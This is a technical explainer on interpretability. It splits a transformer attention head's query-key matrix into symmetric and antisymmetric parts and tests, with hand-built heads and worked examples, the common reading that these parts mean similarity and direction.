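# Splitting Attention's Query-Key Matrix into Symmetric and Antisymmetric Parts as an Interpretability Tool

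## Attention scores and the two parts of the query-key matrix

Transformers are the neural networks behind most current language models and many image models. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. Most of its components process one token at a time, but attention heads let each token gather information from other tokens. The proportions depend on a score that the head computes for every pair of tokens. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads.

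Mechanistic interpretability uses a network's weights and activations to work out what it computes. For an attention head, much of this work is explaining the attention scores, which are determined by the query-key matrix, the product of the head's query and key weights. Like any square matrix, it is the sum of a symmetric part, which scores a pair of tokens the same in both directions, and an antisymmetric part, whose score changes sign when the two tokens swap roles. Several recent papers use this split to describe what heads do. They usually take the symmetric part to measure similarity and the antisymmetric part to track order or direction.

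### From token vectors to attention weights

Let x be the vector of the token gathering information, and y the vector of a token it might gather from. Both have N entries. The head has two trained weight matrices, W_Q and W_K, each with N rows and n columns, where n (the head dimension) is much smaller than N. In GPT-2 small, N is 768 and n is 64.

The head first turns x into a query, q = W_Q^T x, and y into a key, k = W_K^T y, both short vectors with n entries. The score of the pair is their dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. (Standard transformers then divide by the square root of n, which rescales all scores equally and does not affect the split.) The softmax exponentiates each score for a query token and divides by the sum of these exponentials, giving positive weights that sum to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In decoder-only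 models such as GPT-2, which learn to predict the next token, a causal mask removes all later tokens before the softmax. Finally, the head adds up information from the tokens in proportion to their weights. The table of weights for a whole text, with one row per query token, is the attention map.

Writing out the dot product shows that the query and the key are only intermediate steps:

score(x, y) = q^T k = x^T W_Q W_K^T y = x^T M y, where M = W_Q W_K^T.

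Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) introduced this view of the head in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They wrote the attention pattern in one step, without referring to queries or keys, and pointed out that where a head attends is determined separately from what it copies. M determines where it attends. The function x^T M y is called a bilinear form because it is linear in x and linear in y.

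The scores depend on the weights only through M, and many pairs of weight matrices give the same M. For any invertible n-by-n matrix G, replacing W_Q by W_Q G and W_K by W_K G^-T (the transpose of the inverse of G) gives the product W_Q G G^-1 W_K^T = M. Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, study the special case in which G is a rotation, and show that these redundant directions can slow down some training algorithms even though they never affect the output. For interpretability, this means W_Q and W_K have little meaning individually. For example, a head with W_Q = W_K has a symmetric M, but rewriting its weights with an arbitrary G can make the two matrices look unrelated without changing any score.

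M is an N-by-N matrix because query tokens and key tokens are vectors in the same space. In GPT-2 small, it has 589,824 entries, but they depend on only 98,304 weights, and M has rank at most 64. The split is possible because M is square, so one can feed it the same two tokens in either order and compare the results.

### The split, with a small example

The symmetric part S and the antisymmetric part A of M are

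S = (M + M^T)/2 and A = (M - M^T)/2.

The query-key matrix M is the sum of a symmetric part S, which equals its own transpose, and an antisymmetric part A, which equals minus its own transpose. For any vectors x and y, x^T S y = y^T S x and x^T A y = -y^T A x. So x^T S y is the average of the pair's two scores, x^T M y and y^T M x, and x^T A y is half their difference.

No other split of M into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part is possible. Suppose M = S' + A' with S' symmetric and A' antisymmetric. Then M^T = S' - A'. Adding the two equations gives S' = (M + M^T)/2, which is S, and subtracting them gives A' = (M - M^T)/2, which is A.

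The two parts are also orthogonal, meaning that if one multiplies them entry by entry and adds everything up, the result is zero. The entries at (i, j) and (j, i) contribute S_ij A_ij + S_ji A_ji. Since S_ji = S_ij and A_ji = -A_ij, they cancel, and on the diagonal A is zero anyway. Write ||M||^2 for the sum of the squared entries of M, the squared Frobenius norm. Because the cross terms vanish, the squared norms add:

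||M||^2 = ||S||^2 + ||A||^2.

A token's score with itself comes from S alone, because x^T A x is always zero. The number x^T A x equals its own transpose, x^T A^T x, which is -x^T A x because A is antisymmetric, and only zero equals its own negative.

Consider a toy head with two-dimensional token vectors:

```
M = | 1  3 |     S = | 1  2 |     A = |  0  1 |
    | 1  1 |         | 2  1 |         | -1  0 |
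```

Let x = (1, 0) and y = (0, 1). The score is 3 with x as query and y as key, and 1 with the roles swapped. S contributes 2 in both cases, and A contributes +1 in the first and -1 in the second. The score of x with itself is 1, which comes entirely from S. The squared norms are 12 for M, 10 for S and 2 for A.

Sign conventions differ between papers. O'Desky (2026), in *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms*, puts the key token on the left, which replaces M with its transpose. S stays the same and A changes sign, so the choice doesn't affect any measurement of size.

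### What the eigenvalues mean

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and its eigenvalue is the factor. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λ_i and perpendicular eigenvectors p_i of length one, and the score from S is a sum over them:

x^T S y = Σ λ_i (p_i · x)(p_i · y).

When λ_i is positive, two tokens on the same side of direction p_i raise each other's score. When λ_i is negative, they lower it, and tokens on opposite sides raise it. A token's score with itself is the sum of λ_i (p_i · x)^2. The squares cannot be negative, so only negative eigenvalues can push this score below zero. Migliarini uses this in *The Self-Hating Attention Head* to explain a GPT-2 head in which tokens give little weight to copies of themselves. In the toy head, S has eigenvalue 3 in the direction (1, 1) and -1 in the direction (1, -1), so the token (1,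 1) has a score of 6 with itself and the token (1, -1) has a score of -2. Trained heads generally have as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones.

An antisymmetric matrix has no real eigenvalues other than zero. The A of the toy head turns every vector by ninety degrees, so no direction survives as a mere stretch, and its eigenvalues are the imaginary numbers i and -i. In general the nonzero eigenvalues of A come in pairs, iσ and -iσ, and each pair belongs to a plane. If u and v are suitably ordered perpendicular axes of that plane, the plane contributes

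σ [(u · x)(v · y) - (v · x)(u · y)]

to the score. The bracket is the signed area of the parallelogram that x and y span once one projects them onto the plane. It is zero when the two projections point the same way, largest for given lengths when they are at right angles, and it changes sign when x and y swap roles. Because every such contribution needs two axes, the rank of A is always even. Jamil and Kapadia (2026), in *The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention*, describe each pair as a flow between a source and a sink: whatever score one token gains in one direction, the other loses in the reverse direction.

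### How symmetric is a head?

Since the squared norms add, the fraction of ||M||^2 that lies in S is a natural measure of how symmetric a head is. This fraction, called the symmetric share here and symmetric energy by O'Desky, is 1 for a symmetric matrix, 0 for an antisymmetric one and 10/12, or about 0.83, for the toy head.

One can compute it without forming S at all. Expanding the square of (M + M^T)/2 gives ||S||^2 = (||M||^2 + 2Σ M_ij M_ji + ||M^T||^2)/4. The middle sum multiplies each entry by its mirror image across the diagonal, and it equals the trace of M^2 (the sum of the diagonal entries of M times M). M and its transpose have the same norm, so

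share = ||S||^2/||M||^2 = 1/2 + tr(M^2)/(2||M||^2).

For the toy head, tr(M^2) is 8, so the formula gives 1/2 + 8/24, which is again 0.83. Entries that have the same sign as their mirror images push the share up from one half, and entries that have the opposite sign push it down.

For random weights, the product of an off-diagonal entry of M and its mirror image is zero on average. Each of the N diagonal entries is its own mirror image, and together they make up 1/N of the expected squared norm, so the symmetric part's expected share is 1/2 + 1/(2N). M is a product of two narrow matrices, so its entries are not independent, but O'Desky proves that for independent Gaussian weights the expected share is the same whatever the head dimension. Flipping the sign of every entry in row i of W_Q flips the sign of M_ij and leaves M_ji unchanged when i ≠ j. The flipped weights are exactly as probable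 as the original ones, so the average of M_ij M_ji / ||M||^2 equals its own negative and must be zero.

The baseline is 0.5007 for GPT-2 small and 0.5001 for a model with N = 5,120. O'Desky also found that randomly initialized heads cluster tightly around one half, so even a modest departure from it in a trained head comes from training. A share of 0.6 is moderately above chance, though it is easy to misread as "mostly symmetric."

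Other papers report the same information on different scales. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager and colleagues, 2025) uses a symmetry score that runs from -1 (antisymmetric) to 1 (symmetric). The score is the difference of the squared norms divided by their sum, which equals 2 × share - 1. The printed formula has an extra factor of 2, which would make the range -2 to 2 instead of the stated -1 to 1. This error also affects the paper's value for a random matrix, given as 8/N. Removing the extra factor and restoring the halves in the definitions of S and A gives 1/N. Jamil and Kapadia use the ratio of the unsquared norms, ρ = ||A||/||S||, so share = 1/(1 + ρ^2).

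| Matrix | Symmetric share | Score from -1 to 1 | Ratio ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Toy head | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Random weights, N = 768 | 0.5007 | 0.0013 | 0.9987 |
| Antisymmetric | 0 | -1 | infinite |

### Splitting the weights or splitting one text's scores

Some published numbers are not comparable even after converting the units, because researchers split two different objects. The weight-level split applies to M and does not depend on any input. The sequence-level split applies to the table of scores a head produces for one text, where the entry in row i and column j is the score of query token i with key token j. Jamil and Kapadia measure both, but their published ratios ρ are sequence-level.

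The two are related. If the rows of a matrix X are the token vectors of the text, the table is X M X^T, its symmetric part is X S X^T and its antisymmetric part is X A X^T. (Rotary position embeddings, which make the matrix depend on the distance between tokens, complicate this.) But the sizes of the parts can differ a great deal. For a text that consists of the tokens (1, 0) and (0, 1), the toy head's table is M itself, with a share of 0.83. For the tokens (2, 1) and (1, 2), the table is

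```
| 13  17 |
| 11  13 |
```

and its share is 0.98. Nothing about the head has changed. The second pair of tokens simply points in more similar directions, and the antisymmetric score shrinks towards zero as two vectors line up. Token vectors in real models often have a sizeable component in common, so a sequence-level share above one half is weaker evidence about the head than the same number at the weight level. Jamil and Kapadia's median ρ of 0.39 for Pythia-410M, an open language model, converts to a share of about 0.87, but one cannot hold that against the random-weight baseline of one half.

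A third option is to split the attention map after the softmax. This is also a sequence-level split, but it no longer corresponds to S and A, because the softmax normalizes each row separately and can turn symmetric scores into an asymmetric map. For example, if two tokens have the symmetric score table with rows (0, 1) and (1, 3), the first token gives the second a weight of 0.73, and the second gives the first a weight of 0.12.

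### Similarity and direction as a hypothesis

Most of the papers interpret the two parts. Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh (2026), in *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation*, derive the swap rules for S and A and conclude directly that S captures "mutual content-similarity patterns" and A "directional attention patterns". Jamil and Kapadia call the symmetric part of the score table "an undirected similarity score" and the antisymmetric part a directional imbalance. According to *Hierarchical Kernel Transformer* (2026), S controls how much two tokens attend to each other and A controls the direction of the asymmetry. Migliarini more cautiously writes that the antisymmetric part "might be involved in encoding ordering".

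The popular reading of S as similarity and A as order or direction is a hypothesis about trained heads, and it needs evidence beyond the definitions. The link to similarity comes from the case where M is the identity matrix, which is symmetric and makes the score the plain dot product of two token vectors, a standard measure of similarity. In general, symmetry only means that S contributes the same amount to the score when the query and key tokens are swapped. If S has a negative eigenvalue, for example, two tokens with opposite components along that eigenvector get a higher score. The contribution from A does depend on which token is the query, but that need not have anything to do with which token comes first in the text.

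An explanation of a network is faithful if it matches the computation the network performs, and so predicts the effects of interventions. The natural intervention here is ablation, which means removing A and S separately from a head's scores and seeing what changes each time. If the popular reading is right, a head without A should still match similar tokens but lose any behavior that depended on order or direction, and a head without S should show the reverse. Researchers need to specify the behavior in advance, because a general drop in performance after removing S would show that S matters, but not that it computes similarity.

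Such experiments have some pitfalls. S usually has twice the rank of M, so it doesn't fit in a head of the original width, and the experimenter has to either replace the attention scores directly or approximate S in the weights. Removing any large part of M does damage, so the result should be compared with the effect of random changes of the same size. A null result can also mislead. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) tested a proposed attention mechanism by altering it in selected heads of a language model. They had to alter roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads to get the effect, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads. They suspect that later heads compensate when an earlier one stops attending.

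A second requirement is that the explanation should not change when the weights are rewritten without changing the attention. Otherwise it describes the notation rather than the head. S and A meet this requirement for some of these rewrites. Replacing W_Q and W_K with W_Q G and W_K G^-T leaves M unchanged, so S and A are unchanged too. Elhage and colleagues note that one can also rotate the space of token vectors, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without altering the model's behavior. This rotates S and A but preserves their norms and eigenvalues.

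Stretching the space, by contrast, can change the symmetric share. If we measure the first coordinate of the toy head's tokens in units four times as large, and multiply the first row and first column of M by four to compensate, every score stays the same, and so do the contributions of S and A to each score. But the symmetric share rises from 0.83 to 0.92. This kind of change preserves the signs of the eigenvalues of S, by Sylvester's law of inertia, but not their sizes. The issue comes up in practice because a researcher can count the scaling factors of a normalization layer as part of M or as part of the token vectors, so a share is only meaningful when that choice is specified.

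Adding the same number to every score in a row can change the symmetric and antisymmetric parts of the score table without changing the attention weights that the softmax produces. This is also why a bias on the keys cancels out. In the table with rows (13, 17) and (11, 13), adding 6 to the second row makes it (17, 19). The attention map is unchanged, but the table is now symmetric, so its antisymmetric part is zero. With three or more tokens, row shifts cannot always remove the whole antisymmetric part, but they can still move score between the two parts.

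The problem is worse in a decoder-only model, because the causal mask discards every score in which the key token comes after the query token. Replacing the discarded half of the table with a mirror image of the other half would make the table symmetric without changing the attention map. Jamil and Kapadia's definition uses the full table, so for GPT-2 and Pythia it includes scores that never reach the softmax. This objection applies less to the weight-level split, because the same M is used for all texts, and "cat" can come before "dog" in one text and after it in another.

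## Small heads built by hand: does symmetric mean similar and antisymmetric mean ordered?

We can test the popular reading by writing down M for a head whose function we already know, computing S and A, and removing each in turn to see what the head does without it. Trained heads are a poor place to start because researchers rarely know exactly what a head did before they deleted part of it. Four small heads are enough to find cases where the reading holds and cases where it fails.

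In these heads, each feature of a token, such as being a verb, has its own unit vector, and a token's vector is the sum of its features' unit vectors. The main building block is the matrix uv^T, where u and v are the unit vectors of two features. It gives a query token with vector x and a key token with vector y the score (u · x)(v · y), which is high when the query token has feature u and the key token has feature v.

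### Matching the same feature

The popular reading holds for a head where M is the identity matrix I, so that S = M and A = 0. If all features are perpendicular, the score between two tokens is the number of features they share. Deleting A changes nothing, while deleting S sets every score to zero, so each token spreads its attention evenly.

A trained head can't have M = I, because the rank of M is at most the head dimension n, but it can compare tokens on a few features. If W_Q and W_K are the same matrix B, then M = BB^T and the score is the dot product of B^T x and B^T y. The score of a token with itself is the squared length of B^T x, which is never negative, so M has no negative eigenvalues. Conversely, every symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues has the form BB^T. We can therefore say that M measures similarity if it is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. For such an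 M, expanding (x - y)^T M (x - y) ≥ 0 shows that the score of x with y is at most the average of the two tokens' scores with themselves.

GPT-2 small has a head that behaves much like this. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) computed the scores of its first layer from the weights alone. They separated the part of the score that depends only on the two tokens from the parts that involve position. In head 1, this token part ranges from about -47 to 127 and is highest when the query and the key are the same token. This doesn't show that the head is symmetric, because A never affects a token's score with itself and could still be large for pairs of different tokens.

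### Matching a partner

Now let u be the direction for opening brackets and v the direction for closing brackets, with u and v perpendicular, and let

M = uv^T + vu^T.

An opening and a closing bracket have a score of 1, whichever of them is the query, and two brackets of the same kind have a score of 0. M is symmetric, so its symmetric share is 1 and A is zero. Yet the head matches tokens that differ in the feature it uses to match them.

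This is possible because M has eigenvalue 1 in the direction u + v and -1 in the direction u - v. The positive eigenvalue contributes 1/2 to the score of any two brackets. The negative one contributes -1/2 if they are of the same kind and +1/2 if they are of opposite kinds, so the totals are 0 and 1 respectively. Without the negative eigenvalue, the head would match brackets with brackets regardless of kind, which would again be similarity. The reading of S in Tiwari and colleagues therefore treats mutual scores and similarity as one property, although the bracket head's scores are mutual and do not measure similarity.

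Partner matching is not an exotic case either. Write q_x and k_x for the query and the key that a head computes from token x. From the definition of S,

2 x^T S y = q_x · k_y + k_x · q_y.

So S compares each token's query with the other's key, and never compares a query with a query or a key with a key. O'Desky makes the same point by proving that, in suitable coordinates, the symmetric part of almost any head with a small enough head dimension is a set of n independent swaps like the one between brackets, plus directions that S ignores. This determines the signs of the eigenvalues but not their magnitudes, so a head whose positive eigenvalues are much larger in magnitude than its negative ones still mostly matches similar tokens.

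Real language models do have bracket-matching heads. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) found a head in a small model that specializes in brackets, quotation marks and other delimiters. It attends mainly to the opening token that the next closing token will match, so the query comes from the token just before the closing bracket, which may be an ordinary word. A decoder-only model also has little use for the reverse match, since an opening bracket cannot attend to a closing bracket that comes later. With the swap matrix, the second opening bracket in "(a) (b)" would attend to the first closing bracket, which is not its partner. So we can't tell from bracket matching whether M is symmetric. A matrix that only lets closing brackets find opening ones could also match them, and it would split quite differently.

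### One-way lookup

Let u be the direction for verbs and v the direction for subjects, again perpendicular, and let M = uv^T. A verb has a score of 1 with a subject, and every other pair has a score of 0, including a subject as query with a verb as key. This head does one thing, and it is hard to imagine a simpler one. But its two parts are

S = (uv^T + vu^T)/2 and A = (uv^T - vu^T)/2,

and each has half of the squared norm. S is the swap matrix from the bracket example, divided by two.

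To see what the parts do after the softmax, we multiply M by 6 and use a four-token text with one verb and one subject, in a model without a causal mask.

| Query and key | Score from M | Score from S | Score from A | Weight with M | Weight with S alone | Weight with A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb, subject | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Subject, verb | 0 | 3 | -3 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.02 |

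In the original head, the subject spreads its attention evenly over the four tokens. With S alone, it gives most of its attention to the verb, and with A alone, it gives the verb almost none. Neither pattern occurs in the original head, where the subject's score for the verb is zero because S contributes 3 and A contributes -3. Deleting one part leaves nothing to cancel the other. So S and A are both well-defined here, but neither is a mechanism that the head contains.

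A researcher could easily miss this in an ablation experiment. The verb gives its subject a weight of 0.87 whether S or A is deleted, so someone who looked only at verbs would conclude that either part alone is sufficient for the lookup. In a decoder-only model, the causal mask hides the side effects whenever the subject comes before its verb. They reappear in a sentence like "The dog barked and the cat slept," where S alone makes "cat" attend to "barked."

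A partial deletion can also do more damage than a complete one. In *SMolLM* (2026), a study of small language models that generate molecules, removing one whole bracket-matching head from the first pass through the model's block reduced the validity of the generated molecules by 23 percentage points. Removing the entire first pass, including that head, reduced it by only 0.5 points. The study uses this as a control to show that the model is not just sensitive to any change in its first pass. The result also shows that the harm from a deletion depends on what the remaining components do without the deleted one.

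One-way lookups are common in trained models. In the same layer of GPT-2 as the same-token head, Kamoda and colleagues found that head 7 helps put split words back together. With "iens" as the query, the key with the highest token score among all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary is "sap," followed by "Al," as in "sapiens" and "Aliens." With "Jackson" as the query, the top keys include "Peter," "Jesse" and "Michael." They also tested how well each head's token scores pick out pairs that often occur together in web text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Head 7 scored 0.88, and the same-token head scored 0.40.

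Lookups run one way even without a causal mask. In BERT, an encoder-only model, any two words can attend to each other. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) tested both directions for heads that track grammar, and in every relation it lists except objects of prepositions, a word attends to the word it depends on rather than the reverse. According to the paper, this is likely because each word depends on exactly one other word but can have several dependents.

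Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found lookups with a different method. They decomposed the weight matrices of a four-layer language model into rank-one pieces, trained so that any one input needs as few pieces as possible. One query piece is active on some copula verbs (linking verbs such as "is"). Together with a key piece, it detects the word "it" followed by such a verb. Each pair of a query piece and a key piece adds a term proportional to uv^T to the M of a head they share.

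### When the two features overlap

The features in a lookup need not be perpendicular. Let t = u · v, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and -1 if they are opposite. Applying S to u + v gives

S(u + v) = [u (v · u + v · v) + v (u · u + u · v)]/2 = (t + 1)/2 × (u + v),

so u + v is an eigenvector with eigenvalue (t + 1)/2. In the same way, u - v has eigenvalue (t - 1)/2. The trace of M^2 is t^2, so the symmetric share is (1 + t^2)/2. The rest of the squared norm belongs to A, which has two equal singular values (the factors by which it stretches its plane) of sqrt(1 - t^2)/2.

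At t = 1, M is uu^T and the head matches tokens on a single feature. S has one nonzero eigenvalue, 1, and A is zero. At t = -1, M is -uu^T, so two tokens that both have feature u get a lower score. This head is also purely symmetric. For every t below 1, S has a negative eigenvalue, so S does not represent pure similarity even when the head performs a lookup between two closely related features.

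For t = 0.5, the eigenvalues of S are 0.75 and -0.25, each singular value of A is 0.43, and the symmetric share is 0.625. It is tempting to describe such a head as 62.5 percent similarity matching and 37.5 percent directional. But it still performs a single lookup, and the percentages only tell us how much its two features overlap. (O'Desky notes that each singular value of A is the geometric mean of the sizes of the two eigenvalues of S, a relation that trained heads come close to even though they are far from rank one.)

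Any head is a sum of lookups, because the singular value decomposition writes M as Σ σ_i u_i v_i^T with at most n terms. For this sum,

tr(M^2) = Σ σ_i σ_j (v_i · u_j)(v_j · u_i),

where i and j both run over all the lookups. A term with i = j is positive if lookup i has overlapping query and key features. A term with two different lookups matters only if each one's key feature overlaps with the other's query feature, as with the two halves of the bracket head. It raises the symmetric share if the two lookups both raise scores between the features, and lowers it if one raises what the other reduces. So the share measures reciprocity between lookups. If there is none, the share is one half, which is also what random weights give. A share of one half is therefore no evidence that a head is unstructured.

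### Attending to the previous token

The fourth head reads position instead of content. Put the positions of a text on a circle, one step of angle φ apart, so that position i has the vector (cos iφ, sin iφ). Let M be a rotation by one step:

```
M = | cos φ  -sin φ |
    | sin φ   cos φ |
```

M turns the vector of position j into that of position j + 1. If Δ = (i - j)φ is the angle between the query at position i and the key at position j, the score is cos(Δ - φ). It is highest at Δ = φ, so each token attends to the one before it. The two parts of M correspond to the two terms of a familiar identity:

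cos(Δ - φ) = cos φ cos Δ + sin φ sin Δ.

The first term comes from S, which is cos φ times the identity matrix, and the second comes from A, which holds the sin φ entries. The symmetric share is cos^2 φ.

With φ = 0.1 radians, about 63 positions fit on the circle, and the symmetric share is 99 percent. Removing A still changes which token the head attends to, even though A contributes so little to the norm. Without A, the score is cos φ cos Δ, which is highest at Δ = 0, so each token attends to itself. Without S, the score is highest a quarter turn away, about 16 tokens back. If we multiply M by 1,000, so that the softmax gives one token nearly all the weight, a token in a decoder-only model gives 0.987 of its attention to the previous token and 0.007 to itself. After we delete A, it gives 0.993 to itself and 0.007 to the previous token.

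One percent of the squared norm can matter this much because the softmax responds only to differences between scores. Before scaling, S gives the current token a score of 0.995 and the previous token 0.990, a difference of only 0.005 in favor of the current token. A gives them 0 and 0.010, so it favors the previous token by 0.010 and outweighs S. Most of the norm of S contributes to a part of the score that neighboring tokens share, which the softmax cancels. *SMolLM* reports a similar result for the activations of whole heads. In all three training runs, the bracket-matching head had the smallest norm of any head in the first pass.

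The symmetric share doesn't even identify the function of the head. With φ = 1 the score still peaks at the previous token, but the share falls to 0.29. What has changed is the distance between neighbors on the circle. (A single circle with such large steps comes back almost to its starting point after six tokens, so a practical head would need to combine several.)

Trained models have something like this simplified circle. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, averaged token vectors at each position over thousands of texts. The averages form a smooth curve, often a spiral, which in GPT-2 lies mostly in about 11 dimensions and is nearly perpendicular to the part of the vectors that reflects the topic of the text, so a head can use position with little interference from topic. Because the curve is smooth, neighboring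 positions are separated by small steps, and with small steps a small A can determine where the head attends. For more than 43 percent of GPT-2's heads, the position part of the score peaks at the current token in over 80 percent of positions. Song and Zhong argue that nearby tokens also get high scores because the position vectors change gradually.

*What Survives the Reset* (2026) describes two trained previous-token heads that work on a similar principle. Their model uses rotary positions, which rotate queries and keys instead of adding position to the token vectors. Fast-rotating pairs of coordinates make the attention scores peak one token back, and without them the heads' previous-token score drops to 0.08. The slow pairs lower the scores of all keys by about the same amount, so that only the previous token's score stays above zero. The paper also builds such a head by hand, setting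 the key's angle ahead of the query's by one position's rotation, as in the matrix M above.

### Order requires position

In the previous-token head, A does encode order, but only because the token vectors contain position. If the token vectors in the verb-subject head contain only content, "bites" gives "dog" the same score in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog," and A contributes the same amount to that score in both. This is true for any A, because the head receives the same two vectors in either case. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) explains that attention doesn't distinguish token order except through masking, so GPT-2 adds a trained position vector to each token's vector.

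If e stands for content and p for position, the contribution of A to a score becomes

(e_i + p_i)^T A (e_j + p_j) = e_i^T A e_j + e_i^T A p_j + p_i^T A e_j + p_i^T A p_j.

Only the last three terms can depend on the tokens' positions. Kamoda and colleagues split the full attention score in GPT-2's first layer the same way and find that the two mixed terms matter less than the pure ones. In later layers, token content and position are harder to separate, because earlier heads may have copied information about a token's neighbors into its vector.

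S can also be sensitive to order. Suppose one coordinate of the token vector is 1/i at position i, and M multiplies the two tokens' values of this coordinate. The score, 1/(ij), is symmetric, but for every query it is highest at the first token of the text. However, S cannot distinguish the previous token from the next one by relative position alone. If the score from S depends only on i - j, symmetry makes it the same for one step back and one step forward.

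### Three meanings of "direction"

Much of the confusion about A comes from the word "direction," which can mean the roles of query and key, the order of the text, or the flow of information. By definition, A concerns only the roles. *Hierarchical Kernel Transformer* likewise defines "reciprocity" as A = 0 and "directionality" as S = 0, without reference to the order of the text.

Order also requires a separate link between roles and positions. This link is explicit in *OrderGPT* (2026), which treats the order in which a language model generates tokens as something to learn. It scores a candidate order by summing each token's attention weights on the tokens before it in that order. If token *a* attends to *b* with weight 0.7 and *b* attends to *a* with weight 0.2, the order "*b*, *a*" scores 0.7 and "*a*, *b*" scores 0.2. The difference between the scores of an order and its reverse depends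 only on the antisymmetric part of the attention map, so a symmetric map produces a tie. However, this splits an attention map, not M. The paper adds that if only one of the two orders is good for the model, one still has to show that the attention score favors that order.

In every head, information flows from the key token to the query token, whatever S and A are. If M = I in a decoder-only model, A is zero, yet the second "cat" in a text can receive information from the first and not the reverse, because the causal mask stops tokens from attending to later ones.

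Jamil and Kapadia confuse the roles of query and key with the flow of information when they call the antisymmetric part "routing" and describe it as conservative transport, which moves information without creating or destroying any. In their example sentence, "The cat sat on the mat," the antisymmetric part adds 2 to the score of "The" as query with "cat" as key, and subtracts 2 when the roles are reversed. These changes in score sum to zero, but information moves in proportion to the attention weights, not the scores. If all other scores are zero and there is no mask, the weight that "The" gives "cat" rises by 0.43, from 0.17 to 0.60, while the weight that "cat" gives "The" falls by only 0.14. With a causal mask, the gain disappears because "The" comes first and can't attend to "cat."

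## What the matrix leaves out: rotary positions, biases and normalization

The hand-built heads computed their scores using only x^T M y. Most trained models also rotate the queries and keys, add biases to them, or rescale the token vectors before they reach the head. Each of these changes what we can learn about a head from S and A.

### A different matrix at every distance

Most current language models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which group the n entries of each query and key into n/2 pairs and rotate every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Rotating two vectors by the same angle doesn't change their dot product, so only the difference between the two positions affects the score. For a query d tokens after the key, the head uses

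M_d = W_Q R^d W_K^T,

where R turns each pair back by the angle for one step. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE*, give the same formula with the key on the left, and note that it requires zero biases. A rotary head therefore has a whole family of matrices, and each has its own S and A.

In the smallest case, token vectors have two entries and W_Q and W_K are both the identity matrix. Then

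```
M_d = |  cos dθ   sin dθ |
      | -sin dθ   cos dθ |
```

and the score is

cos(dθ) (x · y) + sin(dθ) (x_1 y_2 - x_2 y_1).

The dot product comes from S and the bracket, which is the signed area between the two vectors, comes from A. The symmetric share is cos^2(dθ). In the original version of RoPE, the fastest pair turns by θ = 1 radian per token, which gives:

| Distance d | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
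|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric share | 100% | 29% | 17% | 98% |

One set of weights is symmetric at distance 0, mostly antisymmetric at distance 2, and almost symmetric again at distance 3. Because cos 3 is -0.99, the head at distance 3 gives its highest scores to tokens that point in opposite directions rather than to similar ones.

Real heads combine many pairs, with angles per token ranging from 1 down to about 0.0001. Suppose a head has n = 128 and W_Q = W_K, with perpendicular columns of length one. Its symmetric share is the average of cos^2(dθ) over the 64 pairs, which is 95 percent at distance 1, 80 percent at distance 10 and 65 percent at distance 100. M_0 describes the slow pairs well because they barely turn over a hundred tokens, but it describes the fast pairs badly. Some models rotate only part of each head. Pythia-70M, for example, rotates a quarter of each head's dimensions.

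M_0 is W_Q W_K^T, the matrix one gets by ignoring RoPE, and O'Desky uses it for rotary models. But these models use M_0 itself only when a token attends to itself, at distance zero, and there the antisymmetric part of M_0, A, contributes nothing to the score.

M_0 doesn't determine the other matrices M_d either. Replacing the weights with W_Q G and W_K G^-T preserves M_0 but usually changes M_d. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) shows that G must commute with the rotations to preserve every M_d, which reduces the number of free parameters in G from n^2 to n. If G doubles the first coordinate in our two-dimensional head, M_0 is still the identity matrix, but the symmetric share at distance 1 rises from 29 to 38 percent.

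### Swapping contents or swapping roles

With RoPE, "swapping the two tokens" can mean two things. We can exchange their contents and leave the positions as they are, which turns x^T M_d y into y^T M_d x. S_d and A_d describe this swap. We can also leave each token where it is and exchange their query and key roles, which also changes the distance to -d and gives y^T M_{-d} x.

In the two-dimensional head, M_2 is 83 percent antisymmetric, but without a mask the score table of any text is perfectly symmetric. Exchanging the query and key roles flips the sign of both sin(dθ) and the bracket, so the score stays the same.

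M_0 is more useful for this second kind of swap. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) folds the rotations and any biases into the token vectors in order to apply the singular value decomposition. With these vectors, W_Q W_K^T gives the exact score at every distance. If the columns of W_Q and W_K are all linearly independent, which is typical when n is at most half of N, one can choose a single transformed vector for each token that works as both query and key. S and A of M_0 then split the full score table exactly.

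This makes M_0 a reasonable choice for a rotary encoder. In a decoder-only model, the causal mask rules out one of the two scores. The split of M_d is more useful there because it compares two texts in which the same words appear d tokens apart in opposite orders.

### Learned positions and ALiBi

Other position schemes keep a single M. O'Desky separates the score into terms that involve both tokens' contents, terms that involve only one, and a constant. With learned absolute positions, as in GPT-2, the content term x^T M y is the same at every distance, and position affects the score only through the terms that contain a position vector. ALiBi (attention with linear biases) uses the score x^T M y - m(i - j), where m is a fixed number for each head, so position affects only the constant.

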